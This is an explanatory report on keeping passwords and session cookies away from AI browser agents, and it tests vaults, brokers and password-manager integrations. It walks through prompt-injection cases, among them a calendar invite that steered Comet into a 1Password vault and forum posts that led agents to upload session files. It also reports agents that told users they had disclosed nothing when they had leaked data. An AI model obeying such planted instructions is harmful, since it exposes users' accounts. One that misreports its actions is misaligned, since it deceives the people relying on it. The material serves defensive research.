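Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's own proxy of this kind, Corvic Security Vault, in the company's account on 27 September 2026. In each of two experiments, they gave code in the sandbox access to one connection, ran a fixed set of probes, and compared the results with their predictions. All 16 probes, in seven categories, had the predicted result.

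In the most useful positive test, part of the GitHub experiment, the code requested the details of the logged-in user without supplying a credential. GitHub returned them, which shows that the vault had added one. The researchers then looked for the credential inside the sandbox, checking 20 environment variables, 12 file locations where programs often keep secrets, and the request as the code had prepared it. They did not find it.

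They also sent requests to three public echo services, which repeat whatever they receive. None of the replies contained the credential. OpenAI's API correctly rejected a request for lack of a key, since the vault should not send GitHub's credential there. Requests to the metadata services of Amazon's and Google's clouds got no answer within six seconds.

The other experiment, which used the economic data service FRED, showed that moving a key into a vault doesn't guarantee that the connection will work. The researchers expected the vault to add FRED's key, but the service replied that the key was missing. FRED requires the key in the web address, and the vault's configuration put it in a header. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately from the 16 security probes because nothing leaked.

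The failure also weakens part of the evidence. Kenney and colleagues explain that a negative result means little without a successful request for comparison, because a sandbox with no network access would also leak nothing. The FRED experiment had no successful authenticated request, so its probes of the echo services can't show on their own that the vault withheld a key it was sending with other requests. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because it repeated some of these probes with a working connection.

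Sixteen probes run by a product's makers can show that its basic functions worked that day, but not how it would hold up against an attacker. Kenney and colleagues are open about this and list what they left out:

- chains of redirects
- DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind a host name after the proxy has checked the name
- theft of new tokens when the vault renews a login
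- the state that MCP sessions keep
- tools that operate a browser
- a permitted service that an attacker has taken over

They also didn't repeat the probes to measure variation or run many requests at once. They didn't verify how the vault encrypts stored keys, isolates customers from one another, deletes data or records administrators' actions.

The experiments did not test a hostile service, and this omission matters most for leaks in replies. The echo services were not permitted to receive the credential, so they had nothing to repeat. A permitted service could send the credential back, and the experiments don't show whether the vault would remove it from the reply.

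### Testing CapSeal

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. They used fixed prompts and scripts to run three kinds of test over HTTP and SSH: a legitimate request, an attempt to make the agent reveal its credential, and an attempt to use the credential at the wrong host or for a forbidden command.

| Result | Each baseline | CapSeal |
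|---|---|---|
| Revealed the HTTP key | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Revealed the SSH key | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Used a credential without permission, HTTP or SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Completed legitimate requests, HTTP or SSH | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The HTTP keys leaked in every trial with the baselines and in none with CapSeal. This is good evidence that the broker works as designed, because its agent had no key to reveal. The result doesn't measure how often real agents leak keys. The baselines' rate of exactly 1.000 probably reflects a script that reliably extracted the key, and a model choosing its own steps would be less predictable.

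The other security results can't show that CapSeal prevents anything. No attempt at unauthorized use succeeded against the baselines, even though they had nothing like CapSeal's limits on hosts and commands, so a broker that enforced no limits could also have scored 0.000. Neither baseline revealed the SSH key, so that test can't show a benefit from CapSeal either. CapSeal's limits may work, but these attacks were too weak to test them.

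Jin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.037 for unauthorized use, which corresponds to about 100 trials for each combination. The interval accounts for chance variation when the same scripts run again, but not for an attacker who tries something else, so more trials of the same kind wouldn't address that risk.

They also measured how much time the broker adds, using HTTP and SSH servers on the local machine. Each figure comes from 500 trials:

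| | Median without a broker | Median with CapSeal | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP | 0.160 ms | 0.309 ms | 0.149 ms |
| SSH | 7.470 ms | 7.678 ms | 0.208 ms |

CapSeal almost doubled the time of a local HTTP request, but the added 0.149 milliseconds is far less than the tens of milliseconds that a request over the internet often takes. For SSH, the added time is much smaller than the normal variation between trials. Jin and colleagues opened the SSH connection before they started timing, so the SSH figure excludes login time. No language model was running during the timed part.

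These figures don't apply to the proxies that Docker and Vercel offer. CapSeal's broker makes each call itself, so it has no encrypted connection to intercept. A hosted proxy has to decrypt each request and encrypt it again, and it may be in another data center.

A better security test would start with attacks that succeed against an unprotected agent run by a live model that can choose its own requests, then repeat them with the broker in place. Researchers have built collections of such attacks. Kenney and colleagues think the most valuable next step for their work is to run one of these collections against a system with a vault.

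## How can a browser agent sign in without seeing the password?

An injection proxy can add an API key after a request has left the agent's sandbox. Logging in to a website is harder because the password has to go into the page first. Suppose one of the bookkeeper's suppliers publishes its invoices only on a website with a login form. Once the password is in the form, other software in the browser can read it until the browser leaves the page.

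Scripts on the page can read the password, including scripts the supplier has added from advertising or analytics companies. The agent's software may read it too, because it captures the page before each step and sends the result to the model. In an example from *AgentTell* (2026), one framework sends the model a numbered list of the page's interactive elements, a screenshot, and the notes the model wrote at earlier steps. If the list includes the contents of form fields, the password enters the model's context. Browsers normally display a password as dots, but a one-time code often appears as plain digits, so a screenshot can capture it. If the model copies the code into its notes, the software sends it again at every later step.

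People can keep a password from the agent by logging in themselves, but then the agent has to stop and wait for them. Wang (2025) writes in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* that users often give the agent their credentials to avoid these interruptions. Wang is the chief technology officer of 1Password, which sells an alternative.

### 1Password for Claude, from pairing to login

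In July 2026, 1Password released an integration that lets Claude use a saved login without reading it. 1Password acts as the credential broker. The integration is in beta and needs a Mac with desktop apps and browser extensions from both 1Password and Anthropic. 1Password's security guide describes how it works.

The Claude and 1Password desktop apps have to pair before Claude can request anything. 1Password checks the Claude app's code signature, which lets macOS verify who published a program. The signature must be valid, the app must be on 1Password's list of trusted partners, and the publisher must be Anthropic's verified Apple developer team. The user then confirms the pairing, which covers one 1Password account and lasts until someone disconnects it.

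Pairing doesn't give the agent any logins. When an agent session starts, the Claude app gives it an identifier, and 1Password issues cryptographic keys for that session. Every later request must include proof that the sender holds those keys, which lets 1Password's extension reject messages from other browser extensions. The keys also keep sessions separate, so a login approved for a session collecting invoices isn't available to one reading email. However, 1Password relies on the Claude app to identify its sessions accurately.

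When the agent reaches the supplier's login page, it requests a login for that site and can add a short reason. 1Password treats the whole request as an untrusted claim. It uses the request to search for matching logins and displays it as plain text so that it can't imitate 1Password's own interface. The user sees a suggested login in the desktop app and can approve it, choose another or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, the user confirms the choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint.

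The desktop app then encrypts the login and sends it to 1Password's browser extension. A relay on the Mac carries the message but can't read or change it. The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk. The agent can see only the login's title, its username or email address, and the websites saved with it.

The extension fills in a login only if the page matches one of those websites. Claude stops reading and tracking the page while the extension enters the password, submits the form and checks that the submission went through, and resumes only after 1Password reports success or failure. The password is no longer on the page after a successful submission. If the submission fails, then before Claude resumes, the extension clears every field it filled, because the form could otherwise still contain the password when Claude next captured the page.

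Cohen and Culea (2026) add in *1Password for Claude* that, after filling in the login, 1Password checks that the page hasn't exposed any secrets, but they don't explain how. The pause appears to depend on Anthropic's software, because 1Password's guide describes the agent as pausing its own reading. If ordinary code enforces the pause, an injected instruction can't make the model skip it, though a bug in that code could still expose the password.

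1Password's extension normally shows login suggestions inside web pages, where an agent could click them and bypass the approval process. Agentic Mode removes these suggestions, along with save prompts and notifications, while an agent controls the tab. It works even for users who haven't connected 1Password to Claude. 1Password's setup guide warns that the mode also prevents users from filling in logins on other websites until they close Claude's tab group.

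### The nine-hour limit and the accepted risks

The browser extension deletes an approved login when the agent reports that its task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. If the bookkeeper approves a login at 9:00 and the agent crashes before reporting completion, the login could stay in the extension's memory until 18:00. Another session couldn't use it, and the extension still wouldn't fill it in on a different website.

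1Password's security guide is unclear about whether the agent can use the login twice during that time. It says an approval lasts until the session ends, but also that the next request will trigger a new prompt. Either way, deleting the login from the extension doesn't log the agent out of the supplier's website.

1Password lists four risks that it accepts, including an attacker who can run code on the Mac, either as an administrator or under the user's account. This exception is broader than CapSeal's, which covers attackers with administrator access. Ordinary malware that the user runs by accident could be enough to interfere with the protections.

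Another risk is that a compromised Claude app could request logins. The user would still have to approve each one, but the prompt would name the real Claude app, so the user would have little reason to refuse a request that resembled the current task.

1Password also cannot control what a website and its scripts do with a submitted password, or what the agent does after signing in. According to its guide, 1Password relies on the safeguards of the agent's developer to govern the agent's behavior.

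### Browserbase: filling a password in a remote browser

1Password's first integration of this kind, released in early access in October 2025, was for Director, an agent from Browserbase. Director's browser runs on Browserbase's servers, so an approved login has to travel over the internet. 1Password's desktop app encrypts the login for a copy of the 1Password extension in the remote browser. The app and the extension exchange new keys after every fill, so someone who obtains the current keys can't decrypt earlier logins.

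The user approves each fill. Browserbase can't list the user's saved items, but 1Password warns that Browserbase may be able to tell whether a matching item exists even if the user refuses the request. An attacker who controlled the requests could therefore try one website after another to learn where the user has accounts, although each attempt would trigger a visible prompt.

The encryption ends at the extension in the remote browser. From there, the password goes into a page on a computer that Browserbase operates, so the user has to trust Browserbase as well as the website. 1Password describes pausing the agent during filling and clearing the form after a failure in its Claude integration, but its guide to the Browserbase integration mentions neither.

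### Chrome: permission that lasts

Chrome can sign Google's agent in to websites with Google Password Manager, so it doesn't need another company's software. The agent must first get the user's confirmation, and the model has no direct access to stored passwords (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Chrome also restricts which websites the agent can use during a task.

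Permission to sign in can outlast the task. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a settings page that lists the websites where the user has allowed Gemini, Google's model, to sign in automatically. A website stays on the list until the user deletes it. If the bookkeeper allows Gemini to sign in to the supplier's website in March and doesn't delete the site from the list, the permission still applies in November.

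Google also offers an agent, Gemini Spark, which can use the user's own Chrome or a remote browser. In the remote browser, a task stops at a login page until the user takes over. This keeps the saved password away from the agent but brings back the interruption that password managers are meant to avoid.

| | 1Password for Claude | 1Password with Browserbase | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | The user's Mac | Browserbase's servers | The user's computer |
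| When the user gives permission | For each request | For each fill | Once per website, until the user removes it |
| What it can fill in | Passwords and one-time codes | Passwords and one-time codes | Saved passwords |
| How it keeps a filled password from the model | The agent stops reading, and the extension clears failed forms | Not described | Not described |

The last row covers only what the companies have published. Google may well hide filled passwords from Gemini's view of the page, but neither Parker nor the help page explains how.

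### Hiding a password from the model and from the page

The pause in 1Password for Claude hides the password from the model, but scripts on the page keep running. If an attacker has added a script to the supplier's login page, that script can copy the password from the form during the pause. People who type their passwords face the same risk.

Credentials differ in how much they reveal to such a script:

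| What the login involves | What a script on the page can read | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Filled password | The whole password | Use it until the owner changes it, though the site may also ask for a code |
| One-time code | The current code, but not the secret that generates codes | Use it for about 30 seconds, usually together with the password |
| Session cookie marked HttpOnly | Nothing | Nothing, because the script can't copy it |
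| Passkey signature | The signature, but not the private key | Sign in at most once, at the site that requested it |

A website can mark a session cookie HttpOnly so that the browser attaches it to requests but withholds it from scripts. A malicious script on the page can still misuse the cookie by sending requests to the website, because the browser will attach the cookie to them. HttpOnly also doesn't restrict software that controls the browser itself, which may include the agent's tools.

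A passkey reveals the least of the credentials a user can log in with, because its private key never enters the page. 1Password notes that a thief can't reuse a stolen signature or turn it into a lasting credential. But 1Password for Claude doesn't support passkeys, and its makers warn that buttons such as "Sign with Google" may not work either. The Browserbase announcement on Business Wire lists passwords and one-time codes, and Google's help page describes only saved passwords. None of the three integrations fills an HttpOnly cookie, because the website sets it after login. The agents therefore rely on passwords, which reveal the most to the page. Ganesan's proposed authenticator would give agents something closer to a passkey.

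A proxy could in principle hide a password from both the model and the page, though neither 1Password integration works this way. The browser would put a placeholder in the form, and the proxy would replace it with the password after the login request left the browser. This would fail on websites whose scripts transform the password before sending it. The proxy would also have to replace the placeholder only in login requests, just as a proxy for API keys should replace one only in the expected header.

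### How closely must the website match?

Website matching prevents a saved login from going to an unrelated site, but the match can be looser than users expect. By default, 1Password can offer a login saved for auth.example.com on support.example.com and other subdomains. If support.example.com has a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts there, the attacker may be able to collect the password saved for auth.example.com.

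1Password treats some shared domains as if each subdomain belonged to a different owner. Users can also require an exact match for a particular login, though this can prevent filling on sites that have login forms at several addresses. According to 1Password, its extension won't fill a login into an iframe, a page embedded in another page, if the embedded page's address doesn't match.

To sign users in to 1Password.com automatically, 1Password's extension used to provide authentication details to any page on a list of domains the company controlled. Some of those addresses carried marketing content from outside platforms, so an attacker who took over one of the platforms might have obtained the details. A researcher, Guy Fischman, reported the weakness, and 1Password found no evidence of a compromise. Version 8.12.21 of the extension accepts only the addresses involved in signing in. A company's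 domain often includes pages that don't need its customers' passwords, so exact matching is better for important logins where it works.

### LoginTrap: a login the task doesn't need

An attacker can also get an agent to log in when its task doesn't require it. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a pop-up to copies of real web pages. The pop-up had a message presenting login as necessary, a fake login button and a close button. The login button led to a form the researchers controlled.

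The attacker in this test didn't know the user's task, the model or the agent's instructions. To write a convincing message, a language model summarized the page and suggested tasks someone might do there. It then wrote several messages, and two other models, one with a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions, predicted what an agent would do after reading each one. If both predicted a click on the login button, the system used the message. Otherwise it rewrote the most promising failures and tried again.

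Guo and colleagues used 80 copied pages and 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding information or comparing products. They gave each agent made-up private information as background for its task and allowed it five steps. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent clicked the fake button and then entered some of that information in the form.

Across four models, agents clicked the button in 93% of tasks on average and entered private information in 86%. The models, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all ran in the same agent software, Browser-Use. Gemini and Claude completed the form most consistently after clicking. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents that are better at finishing tasks may also be better at completing the attacker's task.

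In a second experiment, the researchers kept GPT-4o and changed the agent software. The success rate averaged 79% across three systems, ranging from 68% to 89%. One of them, Skyvern, has a separate component to validate progress, but the researchers think its persistence may have helped it complete the attacker's form.

The agents also had nine attempts at each page. With Browser-Use, every page succeeded at least once against every model, which shows that the attack wasn't limited to a few unusual pages. The result adds less than it seems to, because if attempts were independent and each had an 86% chance of success, all nine would fail only about once in 50 million times.

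These numbers are strong evidence that agents can mistake an unnecessary login for part of their task. They don't measure attacks on a password manager, because the agents already had the private information in their context. All four models are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently. Guo and colleagues report that defenses in the task instructions, the agent's system prompt and a layer that supervises its actions reduced leaks but didn't eliminate them.

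If the bookkeeper's agent used 1Password for Claude instead, it would have no supplier password to type. It could click the fake button and request the login, but the extension checks the website even if the bookkeeper approves the request, so it wouldn't fill in the login at the attacker's address. The agent could still type in anything else it knows, such as the company's address or a customer's phone number, because website matching and login approval don't cover those details.

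The bookkeeper could undo the protection by accident. When a login suggestion is missing, 1Password's troubleshooting advice is to change the website saved with the login to match the page. Following this advice on a fake login page would add the attacker's address to the saved login, so users should first check whether they are on the right site.

### Clickjacking: approval without the user noticing

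A clickjacking attack tricks someone into clicking a hidden button. The researcher Marek Tóth showed at a security conference in August 2025 how to use this attack against password managers' browser extensions. Many extensions insert their menus into the web page itself, where the page's scripts can change how they look. CERT/CC's *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025) explains that a script can make the menu invisible but leave it clickable. A user trying to close a cookie banner might instead tell the password manager to fill in a form.

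Tóth tested 11 password managers and found all of them vulnerable in some form. SecurityWeek reports that the attacks needed zero to five clicks, and most needed one. Tóth said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that one click anywhere on an attacker's website could expose card details, personal data or logins, including one-time codes.

The danger depends on what the extension will fill in on that website. 1Password fills in personal details on any site, so an attacker's own page could collect a name and address. It fills in logins only on matching sites, so an attacker who wants a password must also compromise a page on one of those sites. Before filling in card details, 1Password already showed an alert that the page couldn't hide. In August 2025, it added a similar optional alert for other kinds of data.

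1Password argued that there was no comprehensive technical fix, because some defenses don't work in every browser and others break legitimate websites. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, agrees that no single party can eliminate the problem. It recommends installing updates and limiting autofill when the risk is a concern.

An agent could fall for the same trick, since it also clicks on what looks like a cookie banner. Agentic Mode prevents this by removing the extension's menus from the page. The approval prompt appears in a separate desktop app, where a web page can't cover it or make it invisible. This is a good reason to put approval outside the browser, even though the user has to switch windows.

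The two safeguards stop different attacks:

| Attack | Website matching | Approval in a separate app |
|---|---|---|
| A fake login page at another address requests a saved password | Stops it | Depends on the user noticing |
| A fake form asks for personal details that the agent knows | No effect | No effect, because the agent doesn't need a saved login |
| A hidden menu on an attacker's site triggers a login fill | Stops it | Stops a hidden click from counting as approval |
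| A malicious script runs on the real login page | No effect | Little effect, because the request looks normal |
| An injected instruction makes the agent sign in to a real site unnecessarily | No effect | Gives the user a chance to refuse |

Chrome's lasting permissions protect less well against the last of these attacks. If the supplier's website is already on Gemini's list, the user may not get a prompt that would reveal an unexpected login.

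### Asking a model to keep the password secret

Some developers try to protect passwords by giving them to a separate "credential manager" model, which is instructed never to reveal them, while another model browses the web. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, tested a credential manager that used a tool to read and decrypt passwords saved in Chrome, then typed them into forms. The passwords were therefore in that model's context, even though its instructions forbade it to pass them to other agents.

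In the test, a user asked the agents to reply to an email and visit a product link in it. The link led to a fake page on ebuy.shop that said "Amazon Sign In". The user had a saved password for amazon.com. The attack was meant to make a shopping agent ask the credential manager to fill in the Amazon login on the fake page.

Malla and Siby compared this team of agents with a single agent that had the same tools. They tested both with four models under three conditions: ordinary instructions, stricter security instructions, and a mode that made the agents plan before acting. They ran each combination 12 times, for a total of 288 runs. The agents gave the attacker the complete username and password in 241 runs (84%), and only one of them in two more.

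| Model | Runs that leaked the full login |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% |

GPT-5.4 leaked the full login in 11% of runs as a single agent, but in 69% as a team of agents with a separate credential manager. Malla and Siby suggest that suspicious details disappear as agents summarize the task for one another. The credential manager may then receive only an instruction from a trusted agent to fill in an Amazon login.

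The stricter instructions barely changed the results for the Claude models. They reduced leaks from 100% to 75% for teams running GPT-5.2 and from 92% to 58% for those running GPT-5.4, but with only 12 runs in each group, chance could explain either reduction. The planning mode was no more reliable. It also reduced leaks from 92% to 58% for the GPT-5.4 team, but increased them from 0% to 33% for the single agent.

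The wording of the stricter instructions may explain part of the failure, so a better prompt might have stopped more attacks. The instructions prohibited the credential manager from repeating, encoding or hinting at a password anywhere except in the password field. The attacker's form had a password field, so typing the password there didn't break that rule. The instructions also had a general reminder to check the context before filling in a password, but no explicit rule to compare the page's address with the website saved for the login.

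In five runs, the agents' final answers flagged a problem, but three of those runs still leaked the login. After finding no saved password for ebuy.shop, the agents searched for Amazon's and submitted it. 1Password's extension uses ordinary code to compare the page's address with the one saved with the login, and refuses to fill in the form if they don't match. It would have blocked this attack in every run, provided the agents had no other way to read the password.

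Stricter instructions worked better in another of Malla and Siby's tests, in which a forum post told the agents to upload a file containing session tokens. These instructions reduced successful attacks to zero in four of the eight combinations of model and agent setup, but some attacks still succeeded in the other four. The instructions for the agent that handled files did include a rule to check the destination before uploading, so explicitly telling a model to make the right check doesn't guarantee that it will.

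## What goes wrong when the browser stays signed in?

Once the supplier's website accepts the bookkeeper's login, a session cookie takes the place of the password. A broker may have kept the password from the agent, but it does not control the cookie.

A thief with a copy of the cookie also skips both the password and the second factor, such as a one-time code, because a website normally checks these only during login. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that malware copies these cookies from infected computers, and criminals trade or sell the access.

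The broker's time limit doesn't end the website's session either. A login cookie in Google's guide for web developers lasts 30 days. With a cookie like that, 20 minutes of work on 5 December would leave a session open until 4 January.

### What a login leaves behind

The term "session cookie" can also mean a cookie that the browser deletes when it closes. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) uses it this way and contrasts it with a persistent cookie, which remains even after the computer is turned off. A website can use either kind to keep a user logged in, and both can last for weeks if an agent's browser runs on a server that long without closing.

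Some websites keep a login token in page storage instead of a cookie, and the site's own scripts can read it there. The browser saves cookies and page storage in a profile, a folder that also contains the browsing history and any passwords saved in the browser. An unlocked password manager also gives access to accounts that the user hasn't signed in to yet.

| What remains | Can a script on the website copy it? | Can the agent's software copy it? |
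|---|---|---|
| Login cookie marked HttpOnly | No, though the browser attaches it to the script's requests | Yes, if it can use the browser's automation interface |
| Token in page storage | Yes | Yes |
| Saved browser profile | No | Yes, if it can read the folder |
| Unlocked password manager | Not normally | It may be able to open the vault and read passwords there |

### Using a session and copying it

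An agent that clicks around in a signed-in browser can do whatever the account allows, but only in that browser, and closing the browser stops it. If the agent can also read the session cookie's value, it can send that value to an attacker, who can use it on another computer after the agent has stopped.

HttpOnly keeps the cookie from scripts on the page, but automation software controls the browser from outside the page. *AuthorityLens* (2026), for example, includes tests that install a missing cookie in a browser and check that later requests carry it. Playwright, a common automation library, can save a browser's cookies and page storage to a file so that the next run starts signed in. A shortened file might look like this:

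```json
{
  "cookies": [
    {
      "name": "session",
      "value": "d81f7a...c2",
      "domain": "supplier.example.com",
      "expires": 1799056800,
      "httpOnly": true
    }
  ]
}
```

The file marks the cookie as HttpOnly, but only browsers enforce that setting, so anyone who opens the file can copy the value. Developers should store these files outside the sandbox and give the model tools for clicking and typing but not for reading cookies. They must also prevent code that the agent runs from connecting to the automation interface.

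Malla and Siby tested whether a web page could get agents to give away a live session. A user asked the agents to buy a product and to search online for a fix if anything went wrong. The shop's checkout page always returned a session error. The researchers planted a forum post that recommended fixing the error by saving the shop's session data to a file and uploading it to a "validation" site, which the attacker ran. The file contained a login token and session cookies.

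They ran the test 72 times with each model, with a mix of single agents and teams, and ordinary and stricter instructions:

| Model | Runs that leaked the session | Runs that warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 10% |

The two figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 add up to more than 100%, so in at least a quarter of its runs it both leaked the session and warned about the attack. The researchers looked for warnings in the agents' final answers, which came after the file had leaked. Dividing the work among several agents raised this model's leak rate from 6% to 58%, but GPT-5.2 leaked more often as a single agent than as a team.

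The shop in this test made copying easy because it returned its session data to any signed-in user who opened a particular address. A real shop probably wouldn't do that. Malla and Siby suggest that an attacker could instead tell the agent to read its own cookies, but they didn't test this. The attack would work only if the agent had a tool that could read cookies.

### Steering Comet into a 1Password vault

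An attacker can steal credentials without copying a session if the agent will open a password vault and read out its contents. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* demonstrates this with Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Perplexity and 1Password had announced a partnership in September 2025 that brought 1Password's extension to Comet. Zenity, a security company, reported the attack to both companies on 3 November.

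The attack required the user to have the 1Password extension installed and unlocked. By default, an unlocked extension also signed the browser in to 1Password's website, where users can view their vaults. In Zenity's test, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours, so unlocking it once could give Comet a way into the vault for that long.

The attacker sent the user a calendar invitation that began with ordinary meeting details and had malicious instructions much further down, where a person was unlikely to scroll. The researchers had made part of the text resemble the way Comet represents buttons and its own system messages. When the user asked Comet to handle the meeting, the agent combined the malicious instructions with the user's request.

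Comet opened the 1Password website, and the extension signed it in. The agent then searched for a saved login, opened it and revealed the password. It sent the username and password to the attacker's server by putting both in a web address and visiting it. It did this in the background while the user looked at the calendar, then reported that it had dealt with the meeting.

In another demonstration, the researchers took over the user's whole 1Password account. Signing in to 1Password on a new device requires the account password and a Secret Key, a long code created on the user's device. Comet opened the account settings, let the extension fill in the current password, and replaced it with one the attacker had chosen. 1Password then offered a new Emergency Kit, a document with the user's email address and Secret Key, and Comet sent both to the attacker.

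Two-factor authentication would have stopped the attacker from signing in with these details. Single sign-on, where employees log in through a central company account, would also have protected a company, because its employees can't change their 1Password passwords themselves. Neither measure would have prevented the login theft in the earlier demonstration, because Comet already had access to the vault.

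Website matching didn't help either, because Comet was on the real 1Password website, where anyone signed in could read the password on the screen.

### How the two companies responded

1Password concluded on 24 November that the attack didn't reveal a vulnerability in its product, but it added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to its website. Hall and Sen (2026) announced the setting on 30 January in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*. They also recommend locking the extension before browsing untrusted content. Another setting makes the extension ask before it fills in a login, and Zenity found that turning on both settings would have prevented the attack.

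Perplexity introduced its own changes on 13 February 2026. It trained its detection system on the attack, made Comet ask for confirmation more often, and let users block the agent from chosen websites. Zenity considers the website block the strongest of these measures, because it works no matter what the agent has read. If the user had blocked 1Password's website, the attack would have failed at the start.

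When Zenity published its findings, users had to turn on these settings themselves. By default, the extension still signed the browser in automatically and stayed unlocked for a long time, so people who hadn't heard of the attack were no safer from that part of it.

Hall and Sen point out that the extension can fill in or open only one item at a time and cannot export everything. This slows a theft but doesn't limit how much can be stolen, because an agent can open one item after another on the website. An attacker who takes over the account gets the whole vault anyway.

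Zenity Labs' demonstration proves that the attack was possible in late 2025, but it doesn't show how often the attack would have worked, because Zenity didn't publish a success rate. Comet has also changed since the test.

### A trusted domain that was too broad

Guy Fischman reported another weakness caused by automatic sign-in. The extension trusted 1Password's marketing pages with authentication details, and an attacker could have exploited this without an agent.

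1Password controlled the addresses of the marketing pages, but other companies' platforms supplied the content for some of them. An attacker who broke into one of those platforms could have added a script that requested the details from a visitor's extension.

### Which agents start out signed in

The Comet attack worked because the agent shared the user's own browser. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, sort web agents by how much of the user's login state they receive:

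| Type of agent | Logins at the start of a task |
|---|---|
| Extension in the user's browser | Every account the user is signed in to |
| New browser on the user's computer | None, but the agent can log in during the task |
| Remote browser | None |
| Remote browser that saves logins | Accounts that the user signed in to during earlier sessions |

In 2025, OpenAI's Operator used a remote browser that could save logins. The user could log in once and stay signed in for later sessions, which avoided repeated logins but left a signed-in browser on OpenAI's computers.

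Google's agent Gemini Spark can work in the user's own Chrome or in a remote browser. In the user's Chrome, according to Google, it can access every site the user can, including those where the user is signed in. If the user turns off the computer, the agent may switch to the remote browser, which has none of those logins. Google warns on its help page that browsing data can then be in two places, but doesn't explain how long a login in the remote browser lasts.

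Anyone choosing a remote browser service should check who can load a saved profile. If the service's profiles had the flaw that hi120ki found in Managed Agents' vaults, one employee's agent could use another employee's signed-in accounts.

### Private data in the agent's context

An agent signed in to several websites can also carry private information from one to another. The browser's same-origin policy stops a script on one website from reading pages on another, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading a bank page and typing its contents into a form on a different site.

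*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In each run, the agent completed a task on a mock private page, such as an email inbox, a bank account or a pharmacy order. It then completed a second task on a mock public page, such as a Reddit thread or a Google form, where the researchers had planted instructions to post the private information. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact information targeted by those instructions on the public page.

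Across the published results, ChatGPT Atlas leaked data in 99 of 150 runs, or 66%. Comet leaked data in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. The type of page made a large difference. BrowserOS, an open-source browser running GPT-5.4, leaked data from an HR website to Reddit in 3% of runs, but leaked data to Google forms in almost every run. Filling in a form normally involves typing in personal details, which may explain the difference.

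When the researchers removed the planted instructions, the agents stopped leaking data between pages they visited one after the other. But agents still leaked data without any attack when the private page was embedded in the public one. BrowserOS included the private data every time the user asked it to summarize the whole page and post the summary.

Wang and colleagues also built a safeguard that labels data with the website it came from. Before the agent writes labeled data on a different website, the browser asks the user for permission. The safeguard eliminated leaks in their tests and made tasks 2% to 6% slower, not counting the time users spend answering the permission requests.

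An agent can also reveal private information through the options it chooses, without writing the information anywhere. In *AgentTell*, agents learned a fact about the user on one website, such as membership in a trade union, and then used another website where some options matched the fact. One such website let people register for an event through their union or without naming any organization. The user had told the agent not to share personal details with any website, and the second website contained no malicious instructions.

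The agents picked the matching option in 61% of the 7,630 sessions in which they had learned such a fact. They picked a given option in only 1.2% of sessions when a different one matched, so a general bias toward certain options doesn't explain the result. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it hadn't disclosed anything.

Each of these sessions began with a new browser profile. The information traveled in the model's context, not in cookies, so deleting the profile between tasks protects against this kind of leak only if the agent's software also clears the context.

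### What each remedy costs in logins

| Remedy | What it limits | What it leaves open | Extra logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| New profile for each task | Access to accounts from earlier tasks | The session for the current task | One per website per task |
| Separate account for the agent | What the agent or a thief can reach | Everything that account allows | None after the initial login |
| Logging out at the website | Later use of the session, including by a thief | Changes made during the session | One per website after each logout |
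| Encrypted saved state that expires | Theft of stored files | Misuse while the browser has the state open | One per website each time it expires |
| Device-bound session | Use of a copied cookie after a few minutes | Misuse in the original browser | None on the same device |

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent collects invoices from 20 supplier websites on each of 21 working days a month. If it starts with a new browser profile every day, it has to log in 420 times a month. If it keeps one profile and the websites use 30-day cookies, it logs in about 20 times. If the saved profile expires weekly, it logs in about 85 times. With 1Password for Claude, the user has to approve every login, and people who see hundreds of prompts may stop reading them.

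**New profiles.** Developers already create a new environment for each task, for reasons other than security. *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes agents that practice on many computer tasks.

The system in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives every attempt its own sandbox, because changes left by an earlier attempt could affect the next one. It prepares upcoming sandboxes while other tasks are running, so agents rarely wait for setup. Preparing new browser profiles in the same way would avoid the wait for a profile to be created, but not the wait to log in.

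A new profile can also look suspicious to websites that try to keep out bots. *Broken Gates* (2026) compared a throwaway Chrome profile with one belonging to a long-established Google account. With the established profile, the few failures on one type of bot check happened because the agent didn't finish logging in, not because the check rejected it. A user who deletes the profile after every task loses that history.

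**Separate accounts.** The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends a dedicated browser profile that is signed in only to the accounts the task requires, with no personal password manager unlocked. It warns that an incognito window isn't a substitute if the agent's extension and the user's logins are still available there. The bookkeeper's company could also ask suppliers for a second account that can download invoices but can't change delivery addresses or payment details. An agent that stayed signed in to that account could do less damage, though some services charge for extra users or don't offer limited accounts.

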